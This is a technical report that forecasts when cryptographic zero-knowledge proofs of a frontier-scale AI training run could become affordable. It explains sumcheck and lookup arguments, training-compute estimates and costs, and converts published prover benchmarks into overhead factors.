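# Forecasting when a frontier-scale AI training run could be cryptographically proved

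## What proving a training run means and what makes it expensive

A cryptographic proof of training is a file that lets an AI developer show that a model was produced by a declared training procedure, without revealing the training data or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The developer is called the prover, and whoever checks the file, perhaps a regulator, is called the verifier. Researchers have built such proofs for small neural networks, and for a light kind of fine-tuning on language models of up to 13 billion parameters. Proving a full training run of one of the largest models is still far from feasible, because producing the proof takes much more computing than the training itself.

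### Why anyone wants one

Regulators want to know how companies train their models, and companies are reluctant to show them. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) designed *zkDL*, one of the early proof systems, for this situation, with an AI company as the prover and a government agency as the verifier. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) adds a commercial case, in which a customer who pays someone else to train a model wants evidence that the contractor used the agreed data and settings.

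Legal interest centers on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in a training run. The EU by default treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties of testing and incident reporting. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which follows the law as consolidated in July 2026, gives this threshold, and the Commission can change it by delegated act. Several American laws, including California's SB 53, set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP instead.

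In the EU, the developer calculates its own training compute. This self-assessment is the first step under the Commission's guidelines, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with this year's amendments marked, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

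The Commission can check these reports itself. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff a few days before that date, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Tests on a finished model show what it can do, which is weak evidence of how many operations went into training it. A proof that covered the whole run would establish that number, because the declared architecture, batch size and number of steps determine it. Such proofs have no official role yet, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not even requested technical standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI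 Act* (2025).

### One training step

Training a language model means repeating one routine. In the forward pass, the developer's machines run a batch of text through the network layer by layer to predict each next token (a word or part of a word). Nearly all of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, with simple non-linear functions in between. A loss function then turns the gap between the predictions and the real text into a single number, the loss. The backward pass works back through the layers to compute the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little.

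The last step is the optimizer update, which changes the weights. Plain gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient. AdamW, a common optimizer for language models, also keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and uses them to compute the change.

Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. A run over 15 trillion tokens, in batches of 15 million, has a million steps. Smaller batches or more text can raise that to several million. A full proof of training has to cover the forward pass, backward pass and weight update of every step.

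### What the proof guarantees

Balan and colleagues give three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof. Completeness means an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means no prover can convince the verifier of a false one. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. In practice, soundness holds only against provers with realistic amounts of computing power, and with a negligible chance of failure. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), soundness means that a trainer cannot pass verification after swapping in weights other than the committed ones or changing the declared architecture.

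A fourth property, succinctness, makes the proof worth having for a training run. The size of the proof and the time to check it grow more slowly than the computation, so a regulator with a laptop could check a run that filled a data center for months.

A cryptographic proof shifts work from the verifier to the prover, who must write the entire computation as algebraic equations and then encode all the values in them so that a single wrong number changes the encoding almost everywhere. The verifier needs this encoding to catch errors by checking only a few random points.

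### A two-by-two product, from start to finish

Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs A, with rows (0.5, 1) and (1.5, −2), by its weights B, with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5).

Proofs run in a finite field, a finite number system with exact arithmetic, such as the integers modulo a prime. So the fractions have to go, and the prover first quantizes: it scales the numbers and rounds them to integers. Doubling is enough here. A becomes (1, 2) and (3, −4), B becomes (2, 1) and (1, 3), and their product C has rows (4, 7) and (2, −9), at four times the true values. With 97 as the prime, −9 is the same number as 88. (GPUs train in floating point, which rounds differently, and proving that exact arithmetic costs extra.)

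Next the prover commits to A, B and C. A commitment is a short fingerprint that binds the prover to a large body of data without revealing it. The prover must commit before it learns the random numbers that every later step depends on, so that it cannot change the matrices once it knows those numbers.

Now for the product itself. The verifier could check every entry of C, but that means redoing the multiplication. Sumcheck, an interactive protocol for checking long sums in a few short rounds, avoids this. It starts by turning each matrix into a polynomial in the row number x and the column number y. For A:

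Ã(x, y) = 1·(1−x)(1−y) + 2·(1−x)y + 3·x(1−y) − 4·xy

At x and y equal to 0 or 1 the formula returns the four entries of A, but it also has a value at every other point of the field. With B̃ and C̃ built in the same way, C is the right product exactly when, for all x and y,

C̃(x, y) = Ã(x, 0)·B̃(0, y) + Ã(x, 1)·B̃(1, y)

The verifier draws a random point, say x = 2 and y = 3. The prover replies that C̃(2, 3) = −75, which is 22 modulo 97, and supports this claim by sending the polynomial g(k) = Ã(2, k)·B̃(k, 3) = −5 + 55k − 120k². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = −5 − 70 = −75, which matches the claim. It then draws a random k, say 4, and computes g(4) = −1705, or 41 modulo 97. To check the whole matrix product, the verifier now only needs to check whether Ã(2, 4)·B̃(4, 3) equals 41 modulo 97.

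To settle that, the prover opens its commitments at the chosen points, revealing Ã(2, 4) = 42, B̃(4, 3) = 31 and C̃(2, 3) = 22, each with a short proof that the value agrees with the fingerprint. Since 42 × 31 = 1302, which is 41 modulo 97, the verifier accepts.

If the prover had written −8 instead of −9, C̃(2, 3) would be 28, but the true g would still add up to 22. The prover would then have to send a false g, and two different polynomials of degree two agree at no more than two points. Including the chance of an unlucky x or y, the chance that the cheat goes undetected is at most 4 in 97. With the 256-bit primes many real systems use, it is below one in 10^75.

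*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two features that a working system adds to this sketch. Plain sumcheck leaks a few values computed from the secret matrices, so real systems hide them. A hash of the messages so far can also replace the verifier's random draws, which turns the conversation into a file that anyone can check later.

The procedure is not worth using for a matrix this small. But multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, while sumcheck needs only 12 rounds, and the prover's work grows with the number of entries, about 17 million per matrix. Proofs therefore work best on matrix multiplication, which makes up most of training, and nearly everything else in training is harder to prove efficiently.

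The next step applies a non-linear activation function to the product C. ReLU, a simple one, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, so C becomes (4, 7) and (2, 0). No short formula of additions and multiplications computes ReLU over a finite field. A lookup argument instead uses a table of all valid input-output pairs, here 97 of them, from (−48, 0) to (48, 48). The prover shows that every pair it used, here (4, 4), (7, 7), (2, 2) and (−9, 0), appears in the table.

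The version that Liao and colleagues use also checks this by comparing sums. It folds each pair into a single number, called s for a used pair and t for a pair in the table, and m counts how often each table row is used. For a random β, the sum of 1/(β + s) over the used pairs must equal the sum of m/(β + t) over the table. A false pair such as (−9, 3) adds a term to the first sum that nothing in the second can match, so the sums differ unless β happens to make them equal.

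The prover also uses lookups for rounding. The entries of C are four times their true values, so if the next layer takes inputs at twice their true values, the prover has to halve every entry, round it and prove the rounding. The backward pass adds two matrix products for each one in the forward pass, and AdamW requires a square root and a division for every weight.

### Where the cost comes from

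Proving a computation is much slower than running it, about a thousand times slower for the fine-tuning step that Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) cite in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. They give four reasons for this and took measurements on six provers to see which reasons matter.

The first is field arithmetic. AI chips get their speed from multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Proof systems compute with field elements, which are about 256 bits wide in systems built on elliptic curves and 31 to 64 bits wide in newer ones. One 256-bit multiplication takes many small integer operations. Until very recently, provers also didn't use tensor cores, the GPU's dedicated matrix units.

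The prover must also account for the witness, which is all the intermediate values of the computation, including every activation, every lookup and, in training, every gradient. Ordinary training can discard most of these soon after use. For one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocates a total of about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory, roughly 200 times what the weights occupy at 16 bits each. The work fits on an 80-gigabyte card only because the prover handles one layer at a time. That step used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, whereas full training has a gradient for every weight.

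The prover has to commit to all of this data. Xia and colleagues cite a case in which committing to and proving a single polynomial with 2^28 coefficients, about 1.1 gigabytes, took 463 seconds on a server CPU. LoRA avoids part of this work because the prover can commit to the frozen weights once and reuse the commitment. Opening those weights took about 11.5 seconds per step whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048, while opening the intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds over the same range. In pretraining, every weight changes at every step, so a prover that handles steps one by one has to commit to a new set of weights each time. Fine-tuning results therefore probably understate the work needed to prove pretraining.

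The last item, moving data between memory and processor, took no more than 8% of proof time wherever Xia and colleagues measured it. Memory capacity is the harder limit. Proving a LoRA step on a 13-billion-parameter model needed 45 gigabytes, which rules out a 40-gigabyte card no matter how much time is available.

No single step dominates proving time. In the LoRA prover, opening commitments took 46.7% of the time on short inputs and 26.1% on long ones. In a prover for plain inference (running a finished model), computing the witness took 44% of the time on the longest input. These figures are a reason to doubt any claim that one faster chip or one clever trick will remove most of the proving time. The breakdown could be different in large-scale pretraining, which none of these measurements cover.

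### From one step to a whole run

A proof of one training step shows, roughly, that a correct update using a batch from the committed dataset turns the weights behind one commitment into the weights behind a second. The next step starts from that second commitment, so the proofs form a chain, but the verifier would still have to check a million of them.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) solves this with recursion. Checking a proof is itself a short computation, and a prover can prove that it was done correctly. So the proof for step 500 covers both the arithmetic of step 500 and a successful check of the proof for step 499, which in turn covered step 498, and so on back to the start. The verifier needs only the last proof. In the paper's system, Kaizen, that proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes 103 milliseconds to check, however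 many steps came before. The prover needs 22 minutes per step for a network of just 10 million parameters.

Kaizen proves ordinary gradient descent. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) covers AdamW and also proves how the trainer picked each batch, which closes an obvious loophole, but only for small LoRA-style adapters. Sun and colleagues instead combine operations of the same shape from many layers and steps into one large proof. The proof then doesn't have to follow the order of training, so a developer who has kept the intermediate values, or can recompute them, could prove distant parts of the run at the same time on different machines.

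Both methods make the proof shorter and quicker to check, but the prover must still go through every step. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) note in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that the work of proving the whole process grows linearly with the number of steps.

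## Stating the question: which run, which proof and what price

Some proofs are cheaper than a full proof of training but establish less. A forecaster therefore has to specify what the proof must establish, which training run it covers, and how much money counts as affordable. These choices can move the forecast date by many years. The least demanding kind of proof leaves little to forecast, because researchers can already come close to producing one on a single GPU.

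### What the proof states

A full proof must cover the training steps and also show that the initial weights came from a random-number generator with a declared seed. Otherwise, a developer could train in secret for months, declare the result to be its initial weights and prove only the last week of training.

A dishonest trainer could exploit the choice of random seed. In experiments with simple classifiers, Tan and colleagues trained 1,000 models that differed only in their seeds. By picking among them, a trainer could reverse up to 13.4% of the confident predictions, and the chosen model would still pass a full proof. Nobody will pay for 1,000 attempts at a run that costs $100 million, but a developer could cheaply repeat the last stages of one. Choosing among seeds doesn't change the number of operations in the declared run, so a proof of training compute would still be valid.

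A sampled proof covers only randomly chosen parts of the run. The developer first commits to a record of the whole run, such as a fingerprint of the weights after every step, and only then learns which steps the verifier wants proved. If the developer faked 1% of the steps, the chance that 460 random picks all miss the fakes is 0.99^460, or about 1%. In a run of a million steps, proving 460 of them takes about 1/2,200 of the work of a full proof, plus the work of committing to the record, which doesn't shrink with the sample.

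Sampling is weak against a single faked step, which is enough to swap in the weights of a different, larger run halfway through. A sample of 460 steps would catch the swap only about once in 2,200 tries. A sampled proof therefore needs an extra check for sudden jumps in the weights.

An outcome proof skips the training and shows only that the finished model has some property. In *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026), for example, the developer commits to the weights, the auditor then picks some text, and the developer proves the committed model's loss on it. The commitment comes first because a developer who knew the text beforehand could train the model on it. The auditor can also ask for proof of other properties, such as the gap in performance between two sets of examples or how strongly the model has memorized a particular passage.

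For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, the proving time is 131 seconds on one A100, an older Nvidia GPU. At that rate, a thousand texts of this length would take the GPU a day and a half. The 131-second figure is the sum of separate benchmarks for the main operations, run on synthetic numbers and partly interpolated, so a complete proof might well take longer. Committing to the weights takes roughly half an hour more (124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters), but the developer does this once per model and can reuse the commitment in later audits.

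This calculation doesn't depend on the number of training steps, so a model trained for a million steps costs no more to certify than one trained for ten. For the same reason, the proof is no evidence of how the developer trained the model. Stolen weights would also pass if they reached the same loss as weights from the declared run.

When the mathematics of training is simple enough, an outcome proof can establish more. The system that Tan and colleagues built proves that a model lies close to the best possible model for a committed dataset. It applies where the loss is strongly convex, meaning roughly that it has the shape of a bowl with a single lowest point. There the distance between a model w and the optimum w* has an upper bound:

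‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ

Here ∇L(w) is the gradient of the loss at w, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. The gradient is zero at the bottom of the bowl, so a small gradient means the model is near the bottom. The prover has to compute only this gradient, at the final weights, however long the training took. In one comparison, the circuit (the set of equations to prove) was up to 246 times smaller than the circuit for proving the whole training process, though in another format it was at most five times smaller.

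This ties the model to its data, but Tan and colleagues tested it on logistic regression and support vector machines, which are small classifiers with bowl-shaped losses. A large language model's loss doesn't have that shape, and developers stop training long before it reaches any lowest point. The bound also holds for any training method, so even if it extended to language models, nobody could use it to work out how many operations a developer performed.

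Answering questions about the run itself, such as what compute or data it used, therefore still requires a proof of the run. The open question is when a full proof will become affordable.

### How large the runs are

Training compute F follows, to a good approximation, from two numbers:

F = 6 × parameters × tokens

In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass has twice as many matrix products, so it adds four more operations. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of the network, so only the parameters that the token uses count. The rule leaves out some of the computation in attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to each other, and this omission becomes significant for very long texts.

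Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 4.05×10^11 × 1.56×10^13, or 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, lists the same figure, but this isn't an independent check because Epoch AI also worked from the parameter count and dataset size.

Most developers publish neither number, which makes the estimates rougher. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. It estimated OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2.1×10^25, GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10^25 and Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 4.6×10^26. For some models it inferred compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size hardly matters to a forecast in which the cost of proving has to fall a thousandfold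 or more.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020. Epoch AI's overview of its findings gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 and lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Another year of fivefold growth would have produced a run of about 2.5×10^27 FLOP, but the overview lists nothing close to that. Growth may have slowed, or developers may have made such runs without disclosing them.

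Recent data suggest that the best models don't need runs of that size. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published internal training data (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital 2026, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*). Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

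"Most" allows for larger runs, and Anthropic's biggest models may well be the exceptions. In a reply to a forum post, backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov guessed that the next model beyond Anthropic's current largest would take about 1.5×10^27 FLOP. Although this is an outsider's guess, it makes 10^27 a reasonable upper end for a forecast. The lower end, 10^25, may become important in law outside Europe too. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended regulating large developers' models from 10^25 instead of 10^26, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In the same article, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models.

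### What counts as part of the run

After pretraining a model on huge amounts of text, developers now use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI, but that share has since become much less reliable. Reinforcement learning changes the final weights, so it belongs in F and a full proof has to cover it. Anthropic's figure of 10^26 also includes it, according to a clarification from McCandlish relayed by backslashN.

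The rule of six operations undercounts this stage. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six more, which makes eight. If the developer trains on only one answer in four, the total is 14 operations per parameter for every token used in training. A full proof has to include the generation, because otherwise the developer could pass off text from anywhere as the model's own.

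The proof doesn't cover discarded experiments, which influence the developer's decisions but aren't connected to the finished model by a chain of weight updates. It also excludes the compute used to generate synthetic training data with another model, because it takes the committed dataset as given. These exclusions are large. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of research and development compute spending that went to the final runs of released models. It was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, over later periods. A regulator who wanted proof of everything a developer computed would face a bill perhaps four to ten times larger, or somewhat less because experiments tend to perform fewer operations per dollar.

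### What a run costs

Denain and Wu convert operations into money with this formula:

cost = F / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Nvidia's H100, a common GPU for training, has a peak speed of 9.89×10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Utilization is the share of that peak that goes into useful training arithmetic. At 40% utilization, which is good but realistic, an H100 does about 4×10^14 useful operations per second, or 1.44×10^18 per hour. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 6.9 million GPU-hours.

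At the commonly assumed price of $2 an hour, the run costs $14 million. H100 rents are now higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53.

| Training compute | GPU-hours (H100) | Days on 100,000 H100s | Cost at $2.00 | Cost at $2.74 | Cost at $3.53 |
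|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | 3 | $14 million | $19 million | $25 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 29 | $140 million | $190 million | $245 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 690 million | 289 | $1.4 billion | $1.9 billion | $2.5 billion |

The middle price is the best of the three because it reflects what customers paid. The utilization figure is less reliable. For pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, Denain and Wu assume utilization of only 15–35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour. Those ranges put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run between $12 million and $56 million. Reinforcement learning uses the chips less efficiently, since much of the time goes into writing text token by token. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilization for it in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, so an operation in this stage can cost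 several times as much as one in pretraining.

Newer chips don't clearly lower the cost of training for someone who rents. The B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, had an implied rental price of $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes's *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). It would have to do about three and a half times as much useful work per hour as an H100 to match its cost per operation. Developers who own their chips pay less. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high, on average, as those based on depreciation plus energy.

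Existing facilities could carry out a training run of 10^27 FLOP. The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At 40% utilization, it would complete the run in 19 days.

Spending on the largest runs grows more slowly than their compute because chips improve. Epoch AI reports that training costs grow 3.5 times per year and that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times per year since 2023. The product is 5.2, close to the yearly growth in compute. Cottier and colleagues had found that costs grew more slowly over a longer period, at 2.4 times per year from 2016, and expected the largest runs to pass a billion dollars by 2027. At $2.74 per chip-hour, a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $950 million to rent.

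### When a proof counts as affordable

The simplest test compares the cost of the proof with the budget of the run it covers. The overhead factor ω is the cost of proving a computation divided by the cost of doing it, with both measured at the same date. The affordability limit β is the largest overhead factor that someone is willing to pay. A β of 0.1 means that the proof may add up to a tenth to the cost of the run, and a β of 1 means that the proof may double the cost. Based on OpenAI's spending in 2024, even doubling the cost of the final runs would have added just under 10% to the company's total R&D compute bill.

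Call today's overhead factor ω0, and let g be the number by which it shrinks each year. After t years the overhead factor is ω0/g^t. The proof becomes affordable when this falls to β, which gives

t = log(ω0/β) / log(g)

If the overhead today is 1,000, a round number used only to show the arithmetic, then with β = 0.1 and g = 3, t = log(10,000)/log(3), or 8.4 years. With β = 1 it is 6.3 years, so spending ten times as much brings the date forward by only about two years. Lowering g from 3 to 2 has a larger effect, delaying the β = 0.1 date from 8.4 to 13.3 years. A sampled proof that does 1/2,200 of the work divides ω0 by 2,200, which brings the date forward by seven years at g = 3 if committing to the record adds little overhead.

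F doesn't appear in the formula because a run ten times larger costs ten times more to prove but also has a budget ten times larger. The cancellation is only approximate, because proofs handle large matrices more efficiently than small ones. In *zkLLMPoT*, a model with 104 times as many parameters needed only 8.3 times as much proving time, excluding the commitment to the weights. That was for a forward pass over a short text, so it is weak evidence about training, but it suggests that the overhead factor won't be worse for larger models.

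Hardware progress also cancels out, provided that training and proving benefit from it equally. If a new chip does both jobs at half the price, ω does not change.

This test suits a law that makes developers pay for their own proofs. Someone else may have a fixed sum of money and one particular run in mind, for example a government that wants to verify a model from 2026 after the fact. Let P0 be the cost of proving that run today and D the sum available. Better algorithms and software divide the cost by a each year, and better prover hardware per dollar divides it by h. After t years the proof costs P0/(a·h)^t, and it comes down to D when

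t = log(P0/D) / log(a·h)

A run of 10^25 FLOP costs $19 million. With an overhead of 1,000, the proof costs $19 billion today. If D is $10 million, a is 2 and h is 1.5, then t = log(1,900)/log(3), or 6.9 years. (The developer would have to keep the data and enough saved weights to reproduce the run exactly, or there would be nothing left to prove.)

Hardware progress now counts, because the sum of money stays the same while chips get cheaper. Ten million dollars is 53% of the cost of the run, so the first test with β = 0.53 starts with the same limit. But in that test hardware gains lower the cost of both the proof and the run, so g is only 2 and the wait becomes 10.9 years. By then the run would cost $230,000 to repeat, and the proof could cost no more than about $120,000. For an old run of fixed size, a limit set as a share of the budget therefore gets stricter every year.

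The remaining case is a fixed sum for whatever the largest run happens to be, as when an agency has a constant budget and must verify each new frontier model. If frontier compute grows by a factor of gF per year, the amount to prove grows with it, and the formula becomes

t = log(P0/D) / log(a·h/gF)

If a·h is no larger than gF, the proof never gets cheaper, so the date never comes. P0, the cost of proving today's largest run, is about $950 billion for 5×10^26 FLOP and an overhead of 1,000. If the agency has $1 billion and gF = 5, then with a·h = 3, as before, the cost rises by two thirds every year and the agency can never afford the proof. With a·h = 10, the cost halves each year and the agency can afford the proof in 9.9 years.

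That last figure is arithmetically correct but economically impossible. If spending on the largest run kept growing 3.5 times per year for 9.9 years, a single run would cost more than $200 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. A constant gF of 5 makes sense for a few years at most. One source of growth may run out soon. Training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the longest duration that makes economic sense, about nine months, around 2027. If nothing replaced that contribution, gF would fall to about 3.6, and the wait in the example would shrink from 9.9 years to 6.7.

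If an agency's budget grew in step with spending on the runs, the first test would apply again. The budget would grow by a factor of 3.5 a year while compute grew by a factor of five, so the cost of proving each operation would have to fall by a factor of about 1.4 a year for the agency to keep up. The cost of training per operation falls at roughly that rate, and an equal gain in prover hardware would be enough.

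## Estimating today's overhead from published provers

The waiting-time formulas start from ω0, today's overhead factor. Nobody has proved a large training run, so a forecaster has to estimate ω0 from proofs of smaller computations, such as one forward pass, one fine-tuning step or one update of a tiny network. Developers report these results in seconds, on different chips and for different amounts of text. One such result, correctly converted, gives an overhead of about 2,000. A widely quoted figure of 500,000 comes from a misreading of the same result.

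### From seconds to an overhead factor

The conversion takes two formulas:

ω = (proving time × hourly price of the prover's chip) / (plain time × hourly price of the training chip)

plain time = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization)

The plain time is how long the training hardware would need for the same work without a proof. The first step in estimating it is to find the number of tokens or images that one proof covers. Papers often put this number in a caption or footnote, where it is easy to miss, and a wrong guess can make the estimate a thousand times too high or too low.

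The next step is to multiply the number of tokens by the number of parameters and by the number of operations per parameter per token. The last factor is two for a forward pass and six for a full training step. It is about four for a LoRA step, because backpropagation still has to pass through the frozen layers but doesn't have to compute gradients for the frozen weights.

Dividing the operation count by a realistic speed gives the time the plain computation would take. Most of the provers below ran on an A100, whose peak is 3.12×10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, it performs 1.25×10^14. Prover developers often publish their own timing of the plain computation, but it may come from an unoptimized script or from a job too small to keep the chip busy. Frontier developers keep their chips busy, so a slow baseline understates the overhead they would face.

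Four corrections remain:

- **Price.** An H100 has about 3.2 times the peak speed of an A100. If it rents for twice as much, training on H100s costs 1.6 times less per operation, and an overhead measured entirely on A100s rises by the same factor if the prover gains nothing from the newer chip.
- **Precision.** The H100 runs 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, so the overhead can double for a developer who trains in 8 bits.
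- **Missing operators.** Some proofs leave out part of the network. In *zkLLMPoT*, softmax (the function that turns attention scores into weights) takes 56–64% of the proving time for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A prover that skipped it would look more than twice as fast.
- **The backward pass.** A proof of inference doesn't cover it, and its proving cost need not grow in step with its arithmetic.

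### Where the figure of 500,000 comes from

The figure comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways for states to check each other's AI development. It matches an ordinary speed of 668 tokens per second multiplied by 803 seconds, which is about 536,000. The 803 seconds is a result for zkLLM, a system that Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) designed to prove the output of large language models. The multiplication makes sense only if zkLLM needs 803 seconds for each token.

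The 803 seconds cover a whole forward pass over 2,048 tokens, for a version of Meta's LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues report both the time and the length, which together give 0.39 seconds per token. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) gives the same length and rounds the time to 15 minutes. Even so, the misreading of 803 seconds as the time for one token has spread. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking inference with less computation, correctly gives 803 seconds per forward pass but then repeats an estimate of 18 days for 2,000 tokens, which is 803 seconds times 2,000.

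At 668 tokens per second, 2,048 tokens take 3.1 seconds, so the proof takes about 260 times as long. But that speed is slow for a model of this size. It would use under 6% of an A100's peak throughput, as can happen when a model writes text one token at a time. In training, the text already exists, so the chip processes all 2,048 tokens at once. The forward pass takes 2 × 1.3×10^10 × 2,048, or 5.3×10^13 operations, which an A100 at 40% utilization finishes in 0.43 seconds. Dividing the proof time of 803 seconds by 0.43 seconds gives an overhead of about 1,900.

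If the overhead shrinks threefold each year, this correction alone brings the forecast date forward by about five years, because the overhead starts at 1,900 instead of 536,000.

Reinforcement learning is partly an exception, because the model does write its answers token by token. A prover can still check a finished answer in one pass, as long as it also proves how the model drew each token from its predicted probabilities. Proving a token then takes about as much work as it does for any other forward pass, but generating the token takes more work than processing it in a single pass. The overhead for this part of a run could therefore be several times lower, closer to the 260.

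### Measured slowdowns that don't match

A measured slowdown should be more reliable than an estimate, but only if the timings for the proof and the plain computation cover the same work. Xia and colleagues ran zkLLM themselves on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and report a slowdown of 249 for 2,048 tokens. Their proof took 47.8 seconds and covered one layer of 32, so the reported slowdown implies that the plain computation took 0.19 seconds. A single layer taking that long would use about 1.5% of the A100's peak throughput, whereas the full 32-layer model would use a normal 48%. The 0.19 seconds is therefore almost certainly the time for the whole model. Proving all 32 layers would take 25.5 minutes, which makes the slowdown about 8,000.

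That is four times the overhead from the original zkLLM result. Xia and colleagues used a reworked public release of the code and a slower version of the A100, which may explain some of the difference. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another run, in which zkLLM took 388 seconds for the same 7-billion-parameter model. If the input was again 2,048 tokens long, the overhead is about 1,700, close to the original. The measured overhead of nominally the same prover can therefore differ fourfold between two laboratories, and no estimate of ω0 can be more precise than that.

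By contrast, VeriLoRA, a later version of the zkLoRA system by Liao and colleagues, reports a higher overhead than its own timings imply. It reports that proving one LoRA step took 122 to 249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the plain step. But on the 3-billion-parameter model, the plain step took 0.89 seconds and the proof 122, a factor of 137.

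Xia and colleagues also measured VeriLoRA and report a slowdown of 11,100 for a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens. Their proof took 253 seconds, which implies that the plain step took 23 milliseconds. An A100 would need at least 0.18 seconds for that step, even at peak speed; 23 milliseconds is about right for a single layer. Counting operations instead gives an overhead of about 550 for this model and 380 for the 13-billion-parameter one.

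VeriLoRA's overhead is surprisingly far below zkLLM's. On a 13-billion-parameter model, VeriLoRA proves a LoRA step in less than half the time zkLLM takes to prove a forward pass, even though the step involves twice the arithmetic and both systems combine sumcheck, lookups and the same style of commitment. The gap could come from better code or from a difference in what the two proofs cover. Until someone runs them side by side, VeriLoRA's lower figure shouldn't simply replace zkLLM's.

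### The systems side by side

We use the same procedure for each system in the table. For the plain times, we assume an A100 at 40% utilization, or an H100 for Attestable. DeepProve and Kaizen ran on CPUs, so we assume that an hour on the CPU server costs the same as an hour on an A100. The VeriLoRA times come from Xia and colleagues because they state the input length.

| System | What the proving time covers | Proving time | Plain FLOP | Plain time | Overhead factor |
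|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Forward pass, 13B parameters, 2,048 tokens | 803 s | 5.3×10^13 | 0.43 s | 1,900 |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Forward pass, 13B parameters, 512 tokens | 131 s | 1.3×10^13 | 0.11 s | 1,200 |
| VeriLoRA | LoRA step, 7B parameters, 2,048 tokens | 253 s | 5.7×10^13 | 0.46 s | 550 |
| VeriLoRA | LoRA step, 13B parameters, 2,048 tokens | 327 s | 1.1×10^14 | 0.85 s | 380 |
| VFT | LoRA step, 2,048 tokens | 17–31 s | unknown | unknown | unknown |
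| Attestable | One token, 31B parameters | 0.019 s | 6.2×10^10 | 0.16 ms | 120 |
| zkDL | Full training step, 10M parameters, 64 images | 0.85 s | 3.8×10^9 | 0.03 ms | 28,000 |
| DeepProve | One token, 124M parameters | 0.34 s | 2.5×10^8 | 0.002 ms | 170,000 |
| Kaizen | Full training step, 10M parameters, 16 images | 22 min | 1.5×10^10 | 0.12 ms | 11 million |

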